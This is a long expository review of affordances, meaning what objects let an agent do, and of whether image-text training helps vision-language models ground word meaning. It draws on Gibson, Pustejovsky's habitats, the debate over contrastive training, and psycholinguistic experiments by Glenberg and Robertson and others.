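# Affordances as a grounding signal for language understanding in vision-language models

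## Affordances, grounding and vision-language models

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for an agent with a given body and abilities. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant, which is too heavy for it. The term comes from the psychology of perception. Linguists, roboticists and AI researchers have since borrowed it, partly because much of what people say about objects concerns what one can do with them.

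A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that has learned from images and text together and can relate one to the other. Much of its training data consists of pictures with captions. Many of these pictures show affordances in use, with people sitting on things, drinking from them, carrying them or cutting with them. It is an open question whether such pictures help connect a model's words to the things they stand for, and the question involves ideas from psychology, linguistics and machine learning.

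### What an affordance is

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" because he had no word that referred to both an environment and an animal. He uses a seat as an example. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also about knee-high, a person can sit on it. A physicist could measure each of these properties, but whether they afford support or sitting depends on how they compare with a particular body, since knee height differs between a child and an adult. Grasping also depends on the body. An object is graspable if two opposite surfaces are closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can pick up a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

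Affordances are relative to an agent, but they are still matters of fact. Gibson held that a postbox affords letter-mailing to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, whether or not that person wants to mail a letter at the time. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held instead that a postbox invites someone to mail a letter only when they have one to mail. On Gibson's account, both people and models can be wrong about affordances, as when someone mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it.

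Gibson also distinguished an object's affordances from its name. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and someone can see all of these uses without deciding what to call it. Knowing that a thing is a cup is different from knowing what it is good for, though the two usually come together. Gibson further argued that people perceive affordances directly, without first perceiving shape and colour and then working out a use. One can accept his definition of affordances without accepting this much stronger claim.

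### Structure, purpose and position

*Grounding human-object interaction to affordance behavior in multimodal datasets* (Henlein, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of affordance. A Gibsonian affordance is an action that an object's physical structure makes possible, such as grasping a cup by its handle and lifting it. A telic affordance, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is an action that is the object's conventional purpose, such as drinking from the cup, which depends on custom as well as shape. The telic idea comes from the linguist James Pustejovsky, a co-author of the paper.

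Telic and Gibsonian affordances overlap because telic affordances also depend on an object's structure. Nobody could drink from a cup that had no hollow, for example. Henlein and colleagues treat telic affordances as a subset of Gibsonian ones and label an action telic when it qualifies as both. In their scheme, holding a bottle is Gibsonian and drinking from it is telic. The name "Gibsonian" is a little unfair to Gibson, whose own concept included custom from the start. His postbox affords mailing letters only because a postal system exists.

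A cup upside down on a draining board is still for drinking from, but nobody can fill it until someone turns it over. Pustejovsky, in *Dynamic Event Structure and Habitat Theory*, a short paper from 2013, builds this into the meaning of the noun. An object serves its purpose only in the right circumstances, and he writes the dependence as

C → [π]R

which reads: if the context C holds, then every time someone performs the action π, the result R follows. For the cup, C is that it stands upright with its opening clear, π is pouring water into it, and R is that the cup contains water. His own example is a chair, which must be the right way up, with its seat free, and strong enough for the sitter. The arrangement an object must be in before someone can use a given affordance is its habitat for that affordance (nothing to do with where an animal lives).

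The actions an object affords depend on its habitat, such as its orientation. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2022), in *Affordance embeddings for situated language understanding*, note that an upright cup can slide across a table, while a cup on its side can roll. They encode such facts by hand in VoxML, a modelling language for objects and events. A ball can roll in any orientation, so it shares an affordance with the cup but differs in the habitat required for it. A list of verbs for each object would miss this difference.

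### Grounding and the company words keep

Grounding connects words to things, perceptions or actions outside language. Stevan Harnad described the difficulty of making this connection in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) retells it with a person who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The person can match every incoming character to the correct outgoing one, and an observer outside would notice nothing wrong. But each entry leads only to more characters, so the person never learns what any of them means. A program that handles only text is in the same position. The usual remedy is to tie some words to experience and use them to define the rest. People know what chairs are because they have seen them, sat in them and felt the relief of sitting down. Someone who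 has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

By contrast, another tradition has made much progress with text alone. It relies on the distributional hypothesis, the view that the meaning of words can be learned from the contexts in which they occur. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who sees ongchoi described as sautéed with garlic, served over rice and paired with salty sauces, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, especially Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find two divergent theories in their writings. One is confined to linguistic forms, while the other includes the broader context in which people use words, such as the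 presence of a cup on the table when someone says "cup".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Text contains a lot of information about affordances, since people write about things like drinking from cups. Kennington accepts that language models learn about object uses from text, but he denies that this gives a text-only model the concrete meaning of "cup". He calls vision-language models a step in the right direction and adds that images cover only a small part of physical experience. Images leave out weight, heat, and the feel of a handle. The practical question is what images of object use add to what text already supplies.

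"Grounding" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. In conversation research, it means how two speakers check that they have understood each other. In computer vision, "affordance grounding" usually means marking the part of an image where an action can apply, such as the handle of a cup. Affordance localisation is a clearer name for that task, and a model could do it well without that affecting what its words mean.

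### When the setting decides the meaning

Someone holding a full kettle says, "Pass me something to pour this into." If there is a cup, a plate and a paperback on the table, the speaker means the cup. If the cup is full of pencils and there is an empty bowl beside it, the speaker means the bowl. If the cup is empty but upside down, the speaker probably means the cup, and a helpful listener turns it over before passing it. The words are the same in each case and none of them names a container, so the object they refer to depends on what the objects present can do and whether each is in the right habitat to do it.

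This is situated meaning, or what an expression means in a particular setting, given the objects, people and goals present. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, similarly divides the grounding objection to text-based models into two parts. The first is that their knowledge comes only from text. The second concerns reference, the link between "the cat" as used on a given occasion and one particular cat. The first problem is partly resolved in newer models that take in images, but Boleda considers the second unresolved even for them, although they can write quite accurate captions.

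In 2022, Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky illustrated the gap with the question "What am I pointing at?", which a program cannot answer if it cannot see the speaker. They added that a camera would not be enough, because labelling an object is only part of how people recognise and use it. Only tests can settle how far this point still holds for VLMs.

Much of language requires less of the listener than the kettle request does. If there is one cup on the table, a listener only needs to recognise a cup to understand "Pass me the cup". Researchers disagree about how much of ordinary understanding resembles the kettle case. According to the Indexical Hypothesis, a theory in psychology, affordances are central to understanding sentences in general.

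### Meaning as position: embeddings and cosine similarity

Models store words, sentences and images as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item as a point in a space, so that items with similar meanings or uses end up near one another. The simplest kind counts neighbouring words. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, where each number is how often the word at the top occurs close to the word on the left:

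| | cherry | digital | information |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 442 | 5 | 5 |
| data | 8 | 1683 | 3982 |
| computer | 2 | 1670 | 3325 |

Each column of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it keeps common words from scoring highly just because they are common. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For "cherry" and "information", the top is 442×5 + 8×3982 + 2×3325 = 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information", it is 0.996.

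Modern embeddings are shorter and denser than vectors built from counts, and a model learns them. Their values can also be negative, so the cosine between two embeddings can be as low as −1. In large language models, a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it.

A high cosine similarity between two word embeddings is weak evidence of any specific relation between the words. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish similarity from relatedness with the example of coffee and cups, which share almost no features but are related because people drink coffee from cups. For the same reason, "cup" and "drink" may have similar embeddings in a model that has no information about who can drink from what, or which way up the cup must be.

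### How captions train a model

An encoder is a network that turns an input into an embedding. One way to build a VLM is to train an image encoder and a text encoder together until the embedding of each image is close to that of its caption. OpenAI's CLIP made this method, called contrastive training, standard. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) summarises it as raising the similarity of matched pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs don't have to be collected separately. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that they come from pairing each image with the other captions in its batch, the set of examples the model processes at one step.

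An invented example shows what the caption contributes. A photograph shows a woman drinking from a cup, and the batch holds three captions whose cosine similarities with the photograph are currently as follows:

- "a woman drinking from a cup": 0.30
- "a woman washing a cup": 0.25
- "a dog on a beach": 0.05

The model turns these into probabilities with the formula

p(caption i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

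where s is the similarity and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the model separates close scores. With τ at 0.1, the right caption gets about 59 per cent, the washing caption 36 and the dog 5. Training pushes hardest against the washing caption, and the only way to push it down is to register the difference between drinking and washing. Now swap that caption for "a bus in the rain", also at 0.05. The right caption already gets 86 per cent. There is less left to correct, and spotting a woman or a cup is enough to correct it. So a caption teaches the encoder about an action mainly when some rival caption differs in the action alone.

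Larger batches and larger collections make such near misses more likely. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) lists EVA-CLIP, a model of this type, as trained on more than 2 billion image-text pairs from the web.

The other main approach connects an image encoder to an existing language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the connection as a mapping network, which projects the image's embedding into the space the language model uses for text input, and gives LLaVA as its example. The language model then receives the image as if it were text and writes a caption or an answer one word at a time. Because the model is trained to produce the caption, every word in it contributes to training, including the verbs. If the model predicts "washing" where the caption has "drinking", training corrects the error.

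A language model that has just produced "a woman with a cup, …" could guess "drinking" without using the picture, because it learned from text long before it received any images. When a VLM built on such a model correctly reports that a cup is for drinking, the answer may not depend on images.

The two methods can also be combined. According to *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 takes its image encoder from CLIP. Captions therefore shape such a model twice, first when they are used to train the encoder and again when the model learns to generate them. If the encoder's training never required it to distinguish an upright cup from an overturned one, the language model may receive little information about the cup's orientation.

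### What would make affordances a grounding signal

A grounding signal is information, in the training data or at run time, that could connect words to the world. Affordances are a grounding signal only if they are present in the data, the model learns them, and what it learns changes how it understands language.

A caption can omit an affordance that is evident in its picture. Henlein and colleagues point out that the caption "person driving a car" doesn't mention holding a steering wheel. People leave out what seems too obvious to say, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces this habit, known as reporting bias, in public image-text collections. Photographs are also limited, because they show actions, while an affordance is a possible action. A cup on a shelf affords drinking even if nobody in the picture is drinking from it.

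A model has to learn more than word pairings such as "cup" and "drink". A model that had learned only these pairings would answer many test questions correctly, but it would fail when the cup is upside down, when the container is unfamiliar and has no name, or when the agent has no hands. Tests that vary the habitat, the object or the body can distinguish such a model from one that has learned affordances.

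The last condition is the hardest to check, because a model may contain correct information about affordances without using it to interpret a sentence. One test is to change what the objects in a scene can do, keep the words fixed, and see whether the model's interpretation changes, as a person's does when the cup turns out to be full of pencils. Another is to compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images. A text-only model might handle the kettle request well if given a description of the table, which would show that it can use affordances it learned about without images.

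## Theories of how object use enters meaning

Psychologists, computer scientists and linguists have each proposed how an object's possible uses become part of the meaning of a sentence about it. Critics argue that text already contains most of this information, or that people think of actions only after they have understood the sentence. Researchers disagree in the same way about language models and what images could add to them.

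### The Indexical Hypothesis

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, describe understanding as a three-step process, which they call the Indexical Hypothesis. They illustrate it with the sentence "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb".

First, the reader indexes the phrases, connecting each one to a thing. "The chair" may pick out a chair in the room or, if there is none, a typical chair whose look and shape the reader remembers. Next, the reader derives affordances from the thing, not from the word. An adult can sit on a chair, stand on it, or lift it to keep off a snarling dog. Finally, the reader meshes the affordances, combining them into an action that a body could carry out. Syntax guides this step by putting Jareb on the chair and not under it. The goal matters too, because changing a bulb requires height, while someone who wanted to rest would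 sit. If Jareb is a pet fish or a baby, the sentence is still grammatical, but the affordances no longer mesh because neither can stand on a chair.

Bodies and physics limit which actions can mesh. For example, a person can eat while sitting but cannot jump while sitting. Social rules add further limits, such as a museum's rule against sitting on a chair on display. Unlike Gibson, Glenberg and Robertson do not claim that people always perceive affordances directly.

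Grammar can also supply the goal. Kaschak and Glenberg, in *Constructing Meaning*, studied how people understand new verbs made from nouns, such as "to crutch", and found that the construction around the verb suggests a scene. The invented sentence "Ann crutched Ben the apple" has the same form as "Ann handed Ben the apple", so a reader expects the apple to reach Ben. The reader must then find a property of a crutch that could get it there, such as being long and stiff enough to push an apple across a floor.

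The hypothesis predicts how readers will judge sentences they have never seen. For example, a sentence might say that Erik, who has been wading barefoot, dries his feet with his shirt or with his glasses. Neither word is strongly associated with drying, but readers should accept the shirt and reject the glasses, because only the shirt could dry his feet. They should accept the glasses too if they learn that Erik is clowning around in a huge pair carved from sponge. Glenberg and Robertson's experiments found that readers do distinguish sensible uses from senseless ones. If readers' judgements followed word associations instead, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

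Glenberg and Robertson also argued, more strongly, that a system whose symbols are linked only to one another can never separate sensible new combinations from nonsense. Their example is shielding one's face from the wind with a newspaper, which is sensible, or with a matchbook, which is not. Arbitrary codes for "matchbook" and "face" don't show whether one object would cover the other. A program could draw both objects from a detailed description, but it would then be relying on the picture rather than the symbols. It could also reason from stored facts, but with enough facts it could conclude that the matchbook would work, because matchbooks are cardboard, people can recycle cardboard into newsprint, and a sheet of newsprint covers a face. Weighting the facts by how often they hold would give the matchbook a low score, but an odd, workable idea might score just as low, such as ramming half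 a pencil through a tennis ball to make a spinner for a board game.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because showing that two methods of the time had no good way to judge new combinations leaves open whether another method could learn to judge them from text. The claim is about telling cases apart, so a text-only model could refute it by doing so reliably for uses that its training data never mentioned. Glenberg and Robertson also acknowledged gaps in their own theory, including how readers derive affordances and how meshing works.

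In 1997 Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who developed a text model called LSA, suggested adding pictures with and without rabbits to its data so that it could learn which ones go with the word "rabbit". Glenberg and Robertson objected that the program would first have to identify the pictures that contained rabbits. Contrastive training has since answered much of this objection, because the web supplies pictures already paired with captions and the encoder learns which visual features match the text. But a model could match "newspaper" to the right pictures without being able to infer that a newspaper would keep the wind off. If the Indexical Hypothesis is right, images help a model understand language only to the extent that it can extract affordances from them.

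### Requests as filters on possible actions

In 2007 Peter Gorniak and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Laboratory turned a related idea into a working program, described in *Situated Language Understanding as Filtering Perceived Affordances*. They start from the set of actions a person perceives as possible at a given moment. The person may be wrong about some of them, as when someone tries to sit on a realistic paper chair. They treat an object as a bundle of such actions, so a door is something to unlock, open or walk through. Each word in a request then removes some of the possibilities.

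Suppose a listener could do any of eight things: pull a lever, open a door, unlock it, break it, walk through it, unlock a chest, break the chest, or take a key. On hearing "open the door", the listener can use "door" to keep the four actions that involve the door, and "open" to keep one of those. If A is the set of perceived affordances and f is the filter that belongs to each word, then

f_open(f_door(A)) = {open the door}

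When several actions pass the filter, the program picks the most probable one. It gets the probabilities from plan recognition, which means inferring what people are trying to do from what they have done so far.

Gorniak and Roy tested the program on a computer game in which two players had to open doors for each other. Their 90 general rules about the puzzle and the players' likely plans expanded into about 6,500 specific ones. If one player typed "pull the east lever" when the other was far from it, the program planned a route there and predicted the first step.

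Twenty-six people played in pairs, and Gorniak and Roy compared the program's predictions with what listeners did after each instruction. The program was right 72 per cent of the time at best. About half of the instructions that players followed were single words such as "now" or "go", which indicated when to act but very little about what to do. For longer instructions that the listener followed, most of the program's accuracy came from recognising the player's plan from the situation. Using the words as well improved accuracy by 11 per cent over plan recognition alone, and by 8 per cent in sessions kept back for testing.

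The program's designers had described this small world completely, including which lever opened which door, so the program could not represent a player who was mistaken about the puzzle. Gorniak and Roy did not claim that people's minds work the same way in detail.

They proposed that concepts in general consist of perceived affordances. This theory suits "open" better than "freedom", which they could only partly analyze, in terms of being unable to leave a room. The theory would fail for any word that people understand but that doesn't affect which interactions they expect. It also suggests a limit on image-text training, because the information that helped most in the game was what the people had been doing and trying to achieve, and a captioned photograph contains little of that.

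### Writing habitats into the lexicon

Pustejovsky's theory of word meaning, the Generative Lexicon, includes an object's use in the lexical entry for its noun. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy summarise the theory's four roles in *Multimodal Semantics for Affordances and Actions*. The formal role is the kind of thing the object is, the constitutive role is its parts or material, the telic role is its purpose, and the agentive role is how it comes into being. For "letter", the telic role is reading and the agentive role is writing.

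These roles help explain why "Mary began the letter" makes sense without naming an activity, since the hearer takes "reading" or "writing" from the noun. The theory would be much less appealing if hearers could just as easily supply activities unrelated to the noun's entry. Some interpretations already depend on context, since "the goat enjoyed the letter" presumably means that the goat ate it.

VoxML extends these entries to three-dimensional objects that a computer can simulate. The entry for a cup describes a roughly cylindrical, hollow object with a surface and an interior, which is smaller than the agent and movable. It then lists what the cup affords in each habitat. In simplified form:

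| Habitat | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is upright | Put x on the cup | The cup supports x |
| The cup is upright | Put x in the cup | The cup contains x |
| The cup is upright | Grasp the cup | The agent holds the cup |
| The cup is on its side | Roll the cup | The cup rolls |

Each row follows Pustejovsky's formula C → [π]R, with the habitat as C. For the kettle request, a program could use the second row to find an object that can contain water. If the cup is upside down, the precondition fails, and the program could turn the cup over to meet it.

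Such entries are hard to write completely. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy mention drinking as the cup's telic affordance but don't list it in their entry. The entry also allows grasping only when the cup is upright, although people can pick up a cup lying on its side. Other objects need several habitats too. A knife spreads butter when its blade is flat and cuts when the blade is on edge.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy doubt that linking captions to images is enough to capture this knowledge. A computer can link the caption "woman drinking coffee" to boxes around the woman and the cup. A person looking at the picture also understands that the cup's opening has to face up to keep the coffee in, that the woman is holding it by the handle, and that she tilts it towards her open mouth to drink. They accept that a model might ideally learn this from images and captions, but consider it a difficult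 unsolved problem. Reporting bias is part of the difficulty, as Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky point out in their 2022 paper on affordance embeddings, which use VoxML to help programs learn about new objects.

Because VoxML's users can always add another row, no experiment could show that it is false, but one could show that it is unnecessary. If a model trained only on captioned images could identify what a cup affords in every position, nobody would need to write the cup's entry by hand.

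### Objections from text and from the brain

Glenberg and Robertson criticised HAL as well as LSA. HAL also builds a vector for each word from the contexts in which it appears in text. Curt Burgess, one of HAL's developers, replied the same year in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). Burgess objected that the people in the experiments could draw on relevant experience that the models had not received, and complained that Glenberg and Robertson had tested a model of how the mind represents meaning as a model of how the mind processes it.

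Some simple arithmetic supports the second complaint. LSA represents a sentence as the average of its word vectors:

s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

"Erik used his shirt to dry his feet" has eight words, so replacing "shirt" with "glasses" moves the average of the sentence's word vectors by only an eighth of the difference between those two words' vectors. Averaging also discards word order. A model like this would have difficulty distinguishing the sentences even if its vector for "shirt" captured everything about shirts. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against the general claim that meaning can be learned from text. But Landauer and Dumais had used these averages to model how people understand whole passages, so the test was fair for LSA.

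The first complaint changes the question from one of principle to one about data. Burgess and Kevin Lund had already written in 1997 that a model like HAL would build more meaningful representations if it could also learn from the regularities in a person's surroundings. On this view, images provide more of the same kind of evidence as text, and nothing in principle prevents them from helping.

The psychologist Max Louwerse argued that text already contains much of this evidence. In *Embodied Relations Are Encoded in Language* (2008), Louwerse pointed out that word order often reflects physical arrangement. English speakers tend to mention the higher of two things first, as in "attic and basement", so a reader can learn something about their positions without picturing a house. Louwerse accepted that some words need a connection to the world, but thought that readers could often use relations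 between words as a shortcut.

The same could be true of affordances, since people write about pouring things into cups and jugs much more often than onto paperbacks. Louwerse's view would have trouble explaining cases where an object's possible uses affect understanding but patterns in text don't predict them. If the view is right, a VLM might improve after image-text training because the captions gave it more sentences about objects, with the pictures contributing little. *Language and embodiment* takes a middle position, treating language and bodily experience as complementary, and cites computational models that made better predictions when they had perceptual information as well as text.

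A different objection concerns embodied simulation. Brain studies have found that when people understand a verb such as "walk" or "talk", motor areas for the relevant part of the body become active. Gorniak and Roy cite this as a sign of a close link between language and action. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that the activity could be a by-product. People might first understand an abstract concept, and activity might then spread from it to the motor system, much as the word "lemon" can make someone's mouth water although saliva is not part of its meaning. Mahon and Caramazza still held that sensory and motor information enriches the abstract concept in particular situations.

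Studying people with brain damage could help decide between these accounts. Those who lose the ability to use a hammer should also understand the word "hammer" less well if motor processes are an essential part of its meaning, but not if motor activity is a by-product.

This argument weakens the case for simulation more than the case for affordances, because someone can know that a cup holds water without mentally rehearsing pouring. If Mahon and Caramazza are right, a VLM does not need muscles or a motor system, but it still has to learn what people can do with cups.

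*Understanding is not simulating* (2020) makes a related objection using the verbs "stand" and "wait". Standing and waiting can feel exactly the same in the body, but a person who is waiting expects something to happen. Supporters of simulation can reply that readers simulate the expectation as well, but this makes their theory less about the body than it first seemed. Similarly, a photograph of a man at a bus stop shows him standing, but a viewer needs a caption or some knowledge of bus stops to conclude that he is waiting.

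### Can text or images ground a language model?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. They argue that a model trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation because its data does not include the speakers' intentions.

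They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. This works until the other islander reports being chased by a bear, says they have only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out how to use the sticks against the bear.

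The octopus lacks knowledge of affordances here. The story depends on the islanders having written little about sticks as weapons, but a model that has learned from much of the web has been trained on plenty of text on the subject. Such a model could give good advice, but that would not persuade Bender and Koller that it understood the request.

Bender and Koller imagine a model given a lot of English text and a separate collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They conclude that it could not answer questions about the photographs. Captions supply the missing connection, so they can accept that image-text training teaches a model some meaning, as far as the data reveal what people intended to communicate.

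In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues describe five levels of experience that a model could learn from: curated text, the whole web, perception, physical action and social interaction. Image-text training belongs to the perception level.

Bisk and colleagues ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model may learn from text that oranges and baseballs both roll. Perception adds some information about how easily each one deforms, and handling them shows how much force they can take. On this account, captioned images improve on text but cannot fully teach affordances, because the model never acts on an object and sees what happens. If models without such experience answered questions about weight, force and texture just as well as models with it, that would be evidence against the account.

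In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy begin with what people use words to do: describe what they see, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, say things to get what they want, and change their beliefs when someone tells them something. They argue that language models depend too much on patterns in text and too little on goals and beliefs. Of these uses, images help most directly with describing what one sees. If Lake and Murphy are right, image-text training should improve a model's descriptions of cups more than its responses to people who need a cup.

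In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several meanings of "grounding" and consider reference the central one. For a model, the question of reference is what makes one of its internal states about cups, for example. They draw on philosophical theories in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process such as evolution or learning selected it for doing so.

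Feedback from people can provide this kind of selection when it rewards a model for getting facts about the world right, so a text-only model could refer to cups. Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. An image embedding is itself a list of numbers, so someone still has to explain what connects it to the world.

### What theory alone cannot decide

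Part of this dispute is about how to define meaning. Even if a model answered every question about cups correctly, people could still disagree about whether it means anything by "cup". Bender and Koller would ask whether its training gave it access to what speakers intend, while Mollo and Millière would ask what its training selected its internal states to do.

Other questions are empirical. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy expect captions to leave out most of what matters about using an object, while Louwerse's work gives some reason to expect language to preserve a good deal of it. Settling this requires examining the captions people write. None of these theories specifies how much data a model would need. Even if photographs contain information about affordances that text lacks, we cannot tell from theory whether a billion of them would teach a model that an upside-down cup must be turned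 over before it can be filled, or whether the model would use that fact when someone with a full kettle asked for help.

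## Experiments with human readers and listeners

Psychologists have tested three increasingly strong claims about people and affordances. The first is that people know what objects and places let them do. The second is that they use this knowledge to work out what a sentence means. The third is that nobody can understand a sentence about an action without motor simulation, which means partly re-running the movement in the brain areas that control it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone may know that a newspaper would keep the wind off without using that fact when reading, or may use it without motor simulation. Only the third claim would imply that a vision-language model cannot understand sentences about actions, since it has no body to make the movements.

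### What people know about objects and places

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, asked 528 people in China, most of them students, what they could do with 24 objects ranging in size from an apple to an airplane. People saw nine pictures at a time and picked every object that allowed a given action, such as sitting. Each object's profile consisted of 14 percentages, one for each action, giving the share of people who picked the object for that action.

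The researchers then grouped the objects by size and correlated each group's average profile across the actions with that of the next larger group. Most neighbouring groups had correlations above 0.45, but the correlation fell to about zero between objects averaging 77 cm and objects averaging 146 cm. People mostly said that they could grasp, hold or throw objects below this boundary and sit or stand on objects above it. Comparisons between individual objects put the boundary at roughly 105 to 130 cm, which is near human size but shorter than most adults.

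To test whether the body was responsible for the boundary, Feng and colleagues asked new participants to do the task while imagining they were the size of a cat or an elephant. They excluded anyone whose imagined height was between one and two metres, which left 100 people. In the cat group, whose average imagined height was 42 cm, the boundary moved down by one size group. In the elephant group it appeared to move up, because the correlations between neighbouring size groups dropped at two points among the largest objects, but neither drop was statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069).

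In their published assessment of the paper by Feng and colleagues, the editors of *eLife* called the findings valuable and the evidence incomplete. One of the three reviewers rejected the claim that body size had caused the shift, because one group had imagined the cat and another the elephant, and the groups might have differed from the start. The same reviewer wanted many more objects, since size correlates with other properties. This is a serious problem with only 24 objects. Beds and pianos differ from kettles and hammers in much more than size, so a boundary between furniture and hand tools could be mistaken for a boundary at human height.

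The researchers also put the questions to language models, using the objects' names instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed a dip at the same place as people did, though a shallower one. The dip was statistically significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) but not quite for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable dip. Feng and colleagues suggest that the boundary emerges once a model is good enough at language. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered a direct question, while BERT and GPT-2 had to fill a gap in an awkward sentence. OpenAI had built GPT-4 to accept images, so GPT-3.5 is the clearer test of what a model can learn from text alone.

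Another reviewer objected that the models' answers might only reflect that people write mostly about ordinary human behaviour. Feng and colleagues replied that they had used the models to find out whether the boundary could emerge without any experience of handling things, not as independent proof that it exists. The reviewer's objection therefore comes close to explaining the result. If people write about throwing balls and sitting on beds, text records, at least coarsely, which objects suit which actions, and a model can learn this without pictures.

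*Visual Scenes Are Categorized by Function* (Michelle Greene and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people sort scenes by their affordances, meaning what they could do in them. In about five million trials, online volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same kind of place. Other volunteers marked which activities someone could do in each scene, using a list from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days. People tended to put places in the same category when those places shared activities, with a correlation of 0.50. The objects in the scenes (0.33) and visual features from an image-recognition network (0.39) predicted people's sorting less well.

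These correlations cannot show that people sort places by first thinking about activities. Someone might recognise a kitchen from its stove and only then recall that people cook there. In 2018 Iris Groen, Greene and colleagues compared the same kinds of information with brain scans. Activities still predicted how people sorted scenes, but features from an image-recognition network better predicted responses in the brain's scene-processing areas.

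Both lines of work support the claim that people know affordances, and Greene's suggests that this knowledge is linked to the categories people use. Neither required participants to work out what a speaker or writer meant.

### Making sense of unfamiliar uses

Glenberg and Robertson studied what readers do when a sentence describes an object being used in a way they have probably never read about. They tried to ensure that readers could not rely on word association to understand the sentence.

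In one of their 18 stories, Mike is freezing in a brisk wind and needs to cover his face, but he doesn't have enough money for a scarf. He goes into a shop and buys a ski-mask, a newspaper or a matchbook to cover it with. Twenty-four students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison read all three versions of each story and rated how much sense they made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The researchers measured association with cosines from LSA. They wrote the workable and unworkable sentences to have nearly the same cosine with the opening of the story, and the averages were 0.42 and 0.43. They also compared each object with the key word of its sentence, which in Mike's case was "face", and found equally weak links for the workable and unworkable objects. These are the averages across all 18 stories, with the ratings taken from students who judged sense before anything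 else:

| Version | Example | LSA cosine with the key word | Sense rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary object | ski-mask | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Unusual but workable | newspaper | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | matchbook | 0.06 | 1.31 |

Readers rated the newspaper and the matchbook three points apart on a seven-point scale, although the average cosines were identical. The example of Erik drying his feet has the same structure, since "glasses" is about as closely associated with "dry" as "shirt" is. The cosines also did not predict which stories within each row made more sense.

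It is harder to explain why newspapers scored lower than ski-masks. Glenberg and Robertson thought that readers who had seen newspapers rip in a high wind might doubt the plan. But ski-masks are also made to cover faces, and the words "ski-mask" and "face" often occur in similar texts, so the difference could come from the object's purpose, from association, or from both. The experiment shows that people can manage without association, but they may still use it when it is available.

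A second experiment used every object in both roles, in case matchbooks were just odd things to find in a story. In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. It makes sense for her to reach up with a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, or to kneel and scrape beer stains off a floor tile, but the sentences stop making sense if the two tiles are swapped. Forty students each read only one version of each of 17 stories. Among those who rated sense first, the sensible versions got an average rating of 5.34 and the others 2.25, although their average cosines were nearly the same, at 0.31 and 0.30. Association was still related to ratings among the sentences that didn't make sense, where those with higher cosines tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.49).

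The third experiment is the best evidence that affordances contribute to what a sentence means, rather than to how reasonable it seems afterwards. Forty-two students read short stories whose last sentence used a noun as a verb. In one story, Lori's new table has a short leg and everything slides off it. She notices a pile of hardcover books in the corner, and the story ends, "She booked the leg." Another version ends with the same sentence, but in it Lori is late for class and bangs her leg on a chair while searching for a textbook in a pile on the table.

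The students had to paraphrase that sentence. For verbs such as "booked", which already had a different meaning, 96 per cent of paraphrases gave the intended meaning when the story had a use for the object, and 13 per cent did when it didn't. For completely new verbs, such as "magazined" for swatting a fly with a rolled-up magazine, the figures were 96 and 32 per cent. LSA's cosines were again nearly equal for the two kinds of story. A book can prop up a table in both of Lori's stories, but she has a reason to use it that way in only one, so readers were combining the affordance with her goal.

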